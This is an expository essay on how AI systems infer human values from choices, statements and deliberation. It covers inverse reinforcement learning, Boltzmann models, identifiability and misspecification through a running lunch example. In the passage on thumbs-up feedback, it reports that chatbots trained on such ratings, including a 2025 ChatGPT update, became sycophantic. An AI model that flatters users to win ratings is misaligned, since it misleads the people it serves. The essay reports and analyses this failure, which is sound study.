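# Language, Behaviour and Deliberation as Evidence of Human Values

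## Values, evidence and the three kinds of data

An AI system that acts for people needs some account of what they care about. Nobody can observe values directly, so the system or its builders have to infer them from what people do, what they say and write, and what they conclude after thinking a matter through. Economists worked with the first two kinds of evidence long before AI researchers did, and call them revealed preference (taken from choices) and stated preference (taken from words). Deliberation has its own literature, mostly in political theory and ethics. Inferring values is a separate problem from training a system to act on them.

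Different kinds of data can conflict about what the same person wants. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language will infer that she wants toast, while one that learns from choices will infer that she wants cake. Both may do so with confidence, and either could be wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and take the cake in moments of weakness.

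### The target of the inference

A value is something a person cares about and would cite as a reason. By this definition, avocado toast is not one of Alice's values, though health may be, and so may the pleasure of a good cake. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) take a similar definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that values are criteria people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Their example is someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open and should allow some intimacy, but only the intimacy is a value, because being open matters only as a means to meeting there.

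A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A momentary want is narrower, such as a craving that passes within an hour and that the person might disown. In machine learning, a reward function assigns numerical scores to states or outcomes to represent what someone wants. It can represent a value, a preference, a goal or a craving equally well, and the scores alone don't show which.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers often use values, goals and preferences interchangeably. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on maximising a utility, meaning a single score for how much someone wants an outcome.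 The sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because they gathered it by following citations from four well-known papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The people who read the papers for the study also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, the correction would have to be very large for the 21% that defined or described values to become a majority.

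Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the main case against the substitution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference is an ordering of two options with no record of why one ranks higher. People construct these orderings from reasons and values, so a learner that has only the orderings cannot tell how they extend to options the person has never faced. Suppose two people both prefer toast to cake, one for her health and the other because toast is cheaper. If an expensive salad is added to the menu, they will probably rank the salad differently, which no one could have predicted from their original ranking alone.

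Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single score can represent everything people care about. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. A single numerical scale can't represent this, because one option must score higher or both must score the same. Promises are difficult for a different reason. The usual reward function adds up a score for each step, but whether today's action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier, so the designer must include that history in the description of each state.

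*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences also capture too much, because impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads all affect what people choose. Someone who puts career before relationships out of ambition reveals the same preference as someone who does so because others push them to.

Defenders of preferences have long known this and have proposed repairs. Some welfare economists leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction, while others "launder" preferences by correcting them for mistakes. Edelman and colleagues answer that every such repair needs a judgment from outside the preferences, such as which conditions disqualify a choice or how much information counts as full information. They are right, but the same problem applies to values. Taylor's definition requires somebody to decide which criteria are merely instrumental,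 and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this distinction is vague. Any inference from evidence to values includes a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as an error, and no observation can supply that assumption. Preferences are still compact, easy to collect and reasonable evidence about values, but it is a mistake to treat them as the values themselves.

A designer might also aim at something other than values. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets for an AI system. The first two columns below give Gabriel's list, and the third gives what the list seems to imply about evidence.

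| Target | What the system does | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Statements, taken literally |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Statements, read in context |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour implies they prefer | Observed behaviour |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Considered judgments, or choices corrected for error |
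| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Research on well-being, with the person's own words and choices as partial evidence |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Statements of principle and considered judgments |

The choice of target favours some sources of evidence over others. If the target is revealed preference, cake is the right answer by definition, so Alice can't be mistaken. If the target is instructions, the answer is toast. If the target is informed preferences, neither her choice nor her instructions settle the matter, because the answer is whatever she would choose after considering both her health and her fondness for cake. If the target is her interests, her doctor's opinion might count for more than anything she says or does. Part of the disagreement between people who trust behaviour and people who trust words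 is therefore about the target, and more data won't resolve that part.

Defining a value as something a person would cite as a reason favours language and deliberation over behaviour as evidence, because people cite reasons in words. This advantage is limited, since Alice may cite reasons that play no part in how she lives. The definition is also broader than Gabriel's sixth target in one respect, because it covers friendship and good food as well as moral duties.

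### Behaviour, language and deliberation

Observed behaviour consists of choices and actions, such as purchases, clicks and meals eaten, that someone records without asking the person to explain or evaluate them. Language comes in two forms. A statement is something a person says or writes about what they want or value, usually because somebody asked. The written record is existing text, produced for other purposes, that developers use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Deliberation means considering reasons, information or other views, alone or in a group, before making a judgment. A considered judgment is the judgment a person holds afterwards.

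The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a borderline case between language and behaviour. Pressing it is an action, logged alongside clicks, but the button exists to collect evaluations, so a press is a statement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also classes button presses as explicit feedback, in contrast to implicit signals such as gestures or gaze. The paper adds that when a system asks a person to rate particular answers, the designer knows how the system selected them. When rating is optional, the user selects them, and a press probably marks an answer that struck the user as unusually good or bad. The decision to rate is therefore behaviour, even though the rating is a statement.

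Users rarely press the thumbs buttons, and they press them more in some situations than in others. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which examined a chat tool for software developers, found thumbs on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sampled chat sessions, compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated their question and 4,773 in which they reworded it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of its chatbots often skipped the button when the bot asked a clarifying question, and tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Models trained to predict the thumbs therefore came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions.

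A mistake of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. In *expanding on sycophancy*, a post from May 2025, OpenAI gave its early assessment that this signal may have contributed, in combination with other changes.

When a user repeats or rewords a question to a chatbot, the text counts as behaviour because the user is not saying what they want from the chatbot or think of it. A researcher infers the dissatisfaction. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people now also deliberately alter their behaviour on recommendation platforms to steer what they are shown. A click made for that purpose is closer to a message than to a choice of what to watch. Whether data is behaviour or a statement depends on whether the person was giving an evaluation, and a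 log of clicks often does not contain that information.

A vote after a debate is harder to classify because it can fit all three kinds of data. It is a statement, like a thumbs-up, because the voter is judging between options. If the vote decides something, it is also a choice with consequences, and an economist could fairly count it as revealed preference. If the voter listened to the debate and weighed the arguments, the vote also expresses a considered judgment.

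Deliberation therefore reaches the learner through language or behaviour rather than as a third medium. It usually arrives as language, in the form of ballots, survey answers, transcripts or written principles. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what matters in situations such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and turned the answers into short texts called values cards. Because a values card looks much like any other statement, a learner cannot detect the reflection behind it unless somebody records the process too. Deliberation can also arrive as behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, so a house bought after months of viewings would count for more than a chocolate bar bought at the till.

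### From data to values

To get from any of this evidence to a conclusion about values, a learner needs a rule for changing its mind. The standard one is Bayes' rule:

P(values | data) = P(data | values) × P(values) / P(data)

P(values) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to a set of values before seeing the data. P(data | values) is the probability of seeing those data if the person held those values. P(data) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of P(data | values) under the first hypothesis to P(data | values) under the second.

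The term P(data | values) is the observation model, and everything the learner assumes about how people act and talk goes into it. For choices the usual form is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

To find the probability that a person picks an option, the learner computes exp(β × reward) for that option and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. The reliability parameter β sets how closely choices follow the person's values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person picks the best option almost every time. The formula is often called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics.

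Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for the Boltzmann model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The distribution over choices that assumes nothing more has exactly the model's exponential form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the model to demonstrations, comparisons and a person switching a robot off.

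Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to data that do not look like choices. The learner lists the options the person could have taken and works out what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. Switching a robot off becomes a choice between the robot halting and carrying on. An instruction becomes a choice among sentences. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model can infer this because it includes the sentences the person did not choose. Praise and punishment become a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected, because experiments have found that people reward relative to their expectations. A thumbs-up on a mediocre answer may therefore mostly reflect low expectations. The formula treats both statements and behaviour as choices, but with different lists of options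 and different values of β. A learner that gets the options or β wrong will misread the person.

Alice's lunches make a small worked case. Take two hypotheses. If she values toast (shorthand for saying that what she cares about favours toast), toast has reward 1 and cake has reward 0. If she values cake, the numbers are the other way round. The learner starts with even odds and sets β = 1. The chance that Alice picks cake on a given day is then

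- e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73 if she values cake
- 1 / (e + 1) ≈ 0.27 if she values toast

One choice of cake therefore multiplies the odds that she values cake by e, about 2.7. Three choices multiply them by e³, about 20, and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

The apparent strength of this result from three lunches depends entirely on two assumptions, the first of which is the value of β. The same three choices of cake give odds of e to the power 3β, which is about 1.8 to 1 (a probability of 0.65) when β = 0.2 and more than 8,000 to 1 when β = 3. The learner cannot infer β from the choices alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and reward. An eater with strong tastes who chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one with mild tastes who chooses carefully.

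The second assumption is that Alice's three choices are independent given her values, which lets the learner multiply their probabilities. If Alice bought one large cake on Sunday and finished it over three days, she arguably made only one decision, in which case the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the probability is 0.73.

A deeper problem is that the model uses β to treat mistakes as random slips, which average out over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, such as through framing effects and loss aversion. If Alice gives in to the same temptation every afternoon, ten more cakes will push the odds past 400,000 to 1, but the learner will find out nothing about whether she endorses eating them. Her remark about toast would enter the calculation in the same way, with its own observation model and β.

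### What to ask of any source

The first thing to establish about a source is what it covers. Alice's lunches are evidence of what she wants for lunch, but almost no evidence of how she would want a hospital to treat her. Behaviour covers only the situations people actually meet, so it provides little evidence about emergencies, where a wrong inference could matter most. Statements can also cover hypothetical cases, though Metz and colleagues expect people to be less consistent about things they have to imagine than about things they have just observed.

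Metz and colleagues distinguish precision, meaning that a person gives the same answer when asked again, from unbiasedness, meaning that the errors don't lean in one direction. More data improves precision but doesn't reduce bias. They also point out that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward information, because there is nothing to check it against. This is a good reason to want more than one kind of evidence about the same person.

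A source may also lack identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data from it would fit several sets of values. For example, a person who eats cake throughout their life may love cake or may repeatedly give in to temptation. Choosing between these explanations requires a normative assumption, which is better stated explicitly than left implicit in the observation model.

In practice, the choice of data often depends on the effort and expense of collecting it. Clicks take no extra effort from the user, ratings take a moment, and demonstrations and written explanations take real effort, sometimes from experts whose time is expensive. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner able to choose its next question can weigh the information it expects to gain against the effort or expense of asking. For Alice, a month of café receipts takes no extra effort, a direct question takes a few seconds, and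 a proper conversation about food and health might take an hour, which may be longer than she wants to spend discussing lunch.

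## What observed behaviour shows about values

You can say you like something without giving anything up, but choosing it usually means forgoing something else. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines someone who talks at length about composers and concertos, but whose most-played artist on Spotify last year was Taylor Swift, at 847 hours. The listening hours are better evidence of what this person enjoys, because the talk took a few minutes and was probably meant to impress.

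Choices also reflect trade-offs that people would struggle to put into words. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a steep hill, but their routes imply an answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2024 project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. No survey could collect answers on that scale, and the answers might be worse. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) notes that people often judge an option differently when they read a description of it than when they have experienced it.

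Revealed preference theory goes further and treats preference as just a disposition to choose. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* summarises the theory with an example in which Alice prefers cake to toast if she would pick cake when toast was available. If her dispositions meet certain formal consistency conditions, some utility function scores whatever she would pick above the alternatives, and the theory takes that function to be her true utility. No utility function fits if she would pick cake over toast, toast over soup and soup over cake.

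Philosophers still disagree about revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that its recent philosophical defences fail. One defence, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, claims only that revealed preferences can explain behaviour under certain conditions, such as when the environment is a significant cause of it. Economists have meanwhile made the theory more useful. According to *How revealing is revealed preference?*, a lecture from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, newer methods can test whether consumers are consistent, describe how their tastes change, and put tight bounds on the welfare effects of a tax. These are good reasons to use choices as evidence about demand, but they don't support the idea that choice and value are the same thing, because someone who eats cake every day by giving in to temptation chooses as consistently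 as someone who eats it every day because they love it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning step by step

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about how the person plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Rawat and Rust date the inverse method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and show that economists independently developed very similar mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice.

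The learner first needs a description of the situation that gives the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. Suppose Alice's lunch break has three states: she is in the office, at a café, or finished. From the office she can walk to the café and eat there, or eat a sandwich at her desk.

Next, the learner proposes a reward for each step. Let the walk be worth −1, the café meal 10 and the sandwich 5. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two plans are worth:

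- Café: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- Desk: 5

To turn these totals into predictions, the learner can use the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, replacing the immediate reward with the total value of each plan. With β = 1, the formula predicts that Alice will go to the café on about 95% of days.

Finally, the learner compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the rewards. If Alice went to the café on 60 days out of 100, the prediction was too high, and the best fit is a gap of about 0.4 between the two totals instead of 3. Raising the sandwich's reward to 7.6 or cutting the café meal's to 7.1 would fit the record equally well. Many algorithms repeat these steps until they find the reward function that makes the record most probable, while Bayesian versions assign a probability to every candidate function.

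This takes more work than copying what people do, but a copy is of little use when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot directly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danes' preferences from a model of how they own and trade cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

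The two disciplines interpret the randomness in the formula differently, which affects what Alice's choices show about her values. Many AI researchers treat it as error, so the forty days when she ate at her desk could all be mistakes. In the economists' version, Alice always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because she knows things that the observer does not. She may have eaten at her desk on those days because it was raining or she had a deadline.

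### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

Even if the learner knows exactly how Alice plans, including her β and γ, and can watch her indefinitely, several reward functions will still fit her behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how precisely each kind of data can identify the reward function.

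A source of data can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. Each source therefore divides all possible reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and a learner can discover at most which group contains the true one. A second function, g, takes a reward function and returns the result someone needs from it, such as a plan for Alice's lunch. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if every reward function in a group gives the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

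One way to move around within a group is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for final states, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For Alice, let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere:

| | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Eat at the café | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
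| Eat a sandwich at the desk | 5 | 5 |
| Total for the café plan | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 |
| Total for the desk plan | 5 | 5 |

Under the original rewards, Alice dislikes the walk and loves the food, while under the shaped rewards she loves the walk and doesn't care about the food. The totals are the same, so she behaves identically in both cases. An assistant that only has to choose between the café and the desk can use either column. But an assistant that tries to learn what Alice cares about from the shaped rewards could mistakenly recommend a walk.

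How much behaviour reveals about a person's values also depends on how the person plans. If Alice always takes the better option, she will never eat at her desk, whether the sandwich is worth 5 or 1. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she will eat there about one day in 21 when it is worth 5, and about one day in 1,100 when it is worth 1. An observer can therefore use how often she eats there to estimate how much worse the sandwich is, provided that she follows the formula.

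Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann planner whose behaviour the learner knows in every state, only two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action has several possible outcomes, because behaviour depends only on their average reward. Suppose the café's dish of the day is soup half the time and pasta the other half. Rewards of 6 for soup and 4 for pasta average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10, so Alice will order the dish equally often in both cases. But if a new cook serves only soup, the dish is worth 6 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that when the probabilities of outcomes change like this, the learned reward can be almost anything. The result is this strong because they attach rewards to outcomes. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, the second ambiguity would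 disappear.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless when an assistant helps with the same choices it has observed. It becomes a problem when the assistant has to act in new circumstances or explain what someone values. Data from several different environments would narrow the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining sources with different ambiguities can narrow them.

### When nobody knows how the person plans

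Nobody knows exactly how a real person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without this knowledge the ambiguity is far worse. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Behaviour is the product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and limitations.
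2. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). To be generous, suppose the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that more data could not help.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce this behaviour. A planner that ignores the rewards and outputs the behaviour directly is enough. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. The simplicity of a planner and reward function together is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.
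5. Any pair that fits the behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. That takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
6. A few short instructions turn a description of the behaviour into three absurd pairs, which are therefore among the simplest.
7. A pair that people would accept as reasonable is more complex, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

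A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable one. For Alice, who eats cake whenever she can, the candidates include these:

| Planner | Reward for cake and toast | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 and 0 | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 and 0 | Toast |
| Eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 and 0 | Anything |
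| Wants the best option but gives in to temptation | 0 and 1 | Toast |

The first three rows are the absurd pairs. In general, the top row gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, so nobody ever makes a mistake, though it may look sensible for cake. The bottom row is the kind of account Alice's friends might give.

The seventh step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, and their support for it is mostly informal. They point to the anchoring effect, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds about it. These points make the conjecture plausible,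 but part of the result doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable pair, and make the planner aim for the lowest reward wherever it used to aim for the highest, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the original. So even if simplicity did favour the reasonable pair, it would hardly distinguish that pair from its opposite.

Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in a single character. But designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann try counting a program's running time as well as its length, and the absurd pairs still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs,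 but probably lets in others that divide the complexity differently.

A poker player holding a full house of kings and tens decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but she acts sensibly in both cases. An observer could normally tell which she wanted by watching her play when she knew her opponent's cards, but only by assuming that she pursued her aims sensibly.

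Behaviour can also leave an agent's beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world remains after observing its behaviour, and how that affects predictions of what the agent will do in new conditions.

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. This seems right, and it makes the practical problem smaller than the theorem suggests. Nobody seriously believes that Alice is trying to eat the worst lunch available, so a designer can exclude that possibility in one line. It is much harder to choose between an Alice who loves cake and one who gives in to temptation, because reasonable people disagree about such cases.

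### Replies to the argument

One reply is to model the particular mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to identify preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also confirmed that repeated mistakes mislead a learner that treats them as random.

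Hyperbolic discounting is a bias in which the pull of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. A simple version divides each reward by one plus the delay in hours. Suppose Alice gets a reward of 6 from cake as she eats it, and a reward of 10 from toast an hour later, when she feels better for having chosen it. At breakfast, four hours before lunch, cake scores 6/5 = 1.2 and toast scores 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she plans to have toast. At the lunch counter, cake scores 6 and toast scores 10/2 = 5, so she eats cake. A learner that models this bias can explain both the plan and the lapse with a single reward function, in which toast is worth more.

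This improves on treating every cake as a random slip or a sincere preference, but it works only because the modeller has already decided that the pull of nearby cake is a bias. The same record would fit if Alice's tastes simply changed between breakfast and lunch. The modeller also needs a list of biases, and researchers are still adding to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for example, concerns people whose foresight varies with their situation.

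A second reply is to learn the connection between behaviour and reward from cases where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robot arms. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with the correct reward. The network learned to infer reward directly from behaviour, with no theory of planning. Some of the arms systematically reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method still recovered good reward functions when it could reverse the error. In another test, the demonstrating arm only gestured towards where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

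An arm that reaches for the opposite of its goal is close to the backwards planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so the experiment shows that labelled cases can resolve the ambiguity. However, the labels came from the simulator. For people, someone would have to supply thousands of cases in which the person's values were already known, presumably from what people say or conclude on reflection, so behaviour would no longer be the only evidence. The new behaviour must also be the same type as the training examples. A system trained on people who lapse at lunch could badly misread someone who fasts for religious reasons.

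Laidlaw and Russell instead look for choices that reveal more about people's values. When the right decision is obvious, almost everyone makes it, whatever they value. No one would quarantine a traveller who had a perfectly accurate negative test. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement.

The running example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating a healthy patient, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The expected loss is c(1 − q) if she treats and (1 − c)q if she doesn't, so she does best to treat whenever q is at least c. If she starts treating at a probability of 20%, then c is 0.2, and she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary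 treatment.

To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, an observer needs about

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases fall close to the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If close cases are ten times rarer, the observer needs about 740. With no uncertain cases at all, no number of decisions is enough.

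The method can work even if the doctor is somewhat irrational. If she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can still recover c. An observer who doesn't know which tests she ignores can often recover it too, but needs to see more decisions and make further technical assumptions. This is probably the most practical of the replies, because researchers can apply it by studying hard cases. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones. It also assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people often fail to do.

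The last reply is to broaden revealed preference, so that a claim about someone's values should predict both what they do now and what they would do in quite different circumstances, such as having better information or different expectations about other people. If Alice picks toast whenever the cake is out of sight, that is evidence that she chooses cake out of temptation, whereas seeking out cake even when it takes some effort would be evidence against that explanation.

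A theory about Alice has to explain much more to pass such a test than to fit a record of her usual lunches. The theorem still applies, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what the person would do in every situation. Someone could still insist that Alice truly wants cake, but only when she can see it. The data are also hard to obtain, because researchers can create and watch only a few of the circumstances. They have to ask people about the rest, and people can be wrong about themselves. A post on the forum LessWrong, *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes that they will still want apples.

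### How much harm a wrong model does

All of these methods rely on a model of the person, and the model will always be somewhat wrong, a problem researchers call misspecification. How much this matters depends on whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared how much irrational behaviour and misunderstanding that behaviour each harm reward inference. They simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with the standard Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the biases did. In one case, a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward and missed one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good or better,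 but the person had not seen the further one.

People who are still learning what they like pose a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. It studies learners whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can work out such a person's best option, essentially by copying their latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much they value the other options. A recommender could therefore learn that someone likes thrillers best without learning whether they would mind watching a comedy. If the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, however, the frequencies of those choices reveal the full set of rewards.

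Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly optimistic about small errors. They first prove a negative result for continuous actions: a model can be almost exactly right about a person and still lead to a very large error in the reward. To construct such a case, however, they have to place the model's errors at precisely the actions that the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Their main result is a bound that holds under an extra assumption:

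expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average error in the human model

The model's error is the divergence between the action probabilities it predicts and the true ones. The constant k comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that someone who has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla won't switch back as the reward for chocolate rises. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate this assumption.

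The researchers tested the idea on small grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people, who tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the player became more accurate.

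Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that for all the standard models, any error in the discount factor or in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can lead to a reward function that ranks plans very differently from the true one. With unlimited data, an error in β only rescales all the rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

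Alice's lunch break shows why the discount factor γ matters. If we apply potential shaping again, but with Φ = −1,000 at the café, the walk is worth −901 and the café meal 1,010. At γ = 0.9 the café plan still totals 8, so Alice's behaviour doesn't change. At γ = 0.89 the total falls to −2.1, below the 5 for a sandwich, and the advice switches to eating at the desk. Under the original rewards, the same change in γ would lower the café's total only from 8 to 7.9. Estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

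Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumptions behind the optimistic result. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, but two functions can be close by this measure and still rank all plans in opposite orders.

These are fair criticisms, but the two papers also answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee when almost any reward function is possible. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner already knew the form of the reward and had to find only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not have concluded that a walk was worth −901. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what someone cares about, but much safer evidence of how much they care when researchers already know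 what matters to them, as with drivers who trade minutes against hills.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still among them. If it isn't, or if the model of the person is wrong in some other way, the calculation may not reveal the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with the wrong model of behaviour still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

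## What people's own statements show about values

A single remark from Alice can settle a question about her values that years of watching what she eats for lunch cannot. If she says she wishes she could walk past the cake, a learner has a reason to treat the times she eats it as lapses. Speech is also behaviour, and a learner can misread it, but most people would accept that Alice usually means what she says more readily than they would accept any particular theory of how she chooses lunch.

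### How far a statement reaches

Statements differ in how much they imply about cases the speaker did not mention. Suppose Alice has an assistant that orders her lunch:

| Kind of statement | Example | What it implies about other lunches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Order the avocado toast" | Almost nothing, even about what to order if the toast has sold out |
| Praise or blame | "Good choice yesterday" | Similar lunches are probably good, but the assistant has to guess which similarity matters |
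| Description | "Heavy lunches are bad" | Every heavy lunch is worse for it, including dishes Alice has never seen |
| General avowal | "I value my health" | Health counts in favour of a lunch, by an unknown amount |

An assistant can try to guess the reason behind an instruction, but several reasons may fit, as with a bare preference. Praise can be ambiguous too. If yesterday's lunch was toast with soup, delivered early, "good choice" could refer to the toast, the soup or the early delivery. A description such as "heavy" names the feature that matters, so it also applies to new dishes, though the assistant still has to decide which dishes count as heavy.

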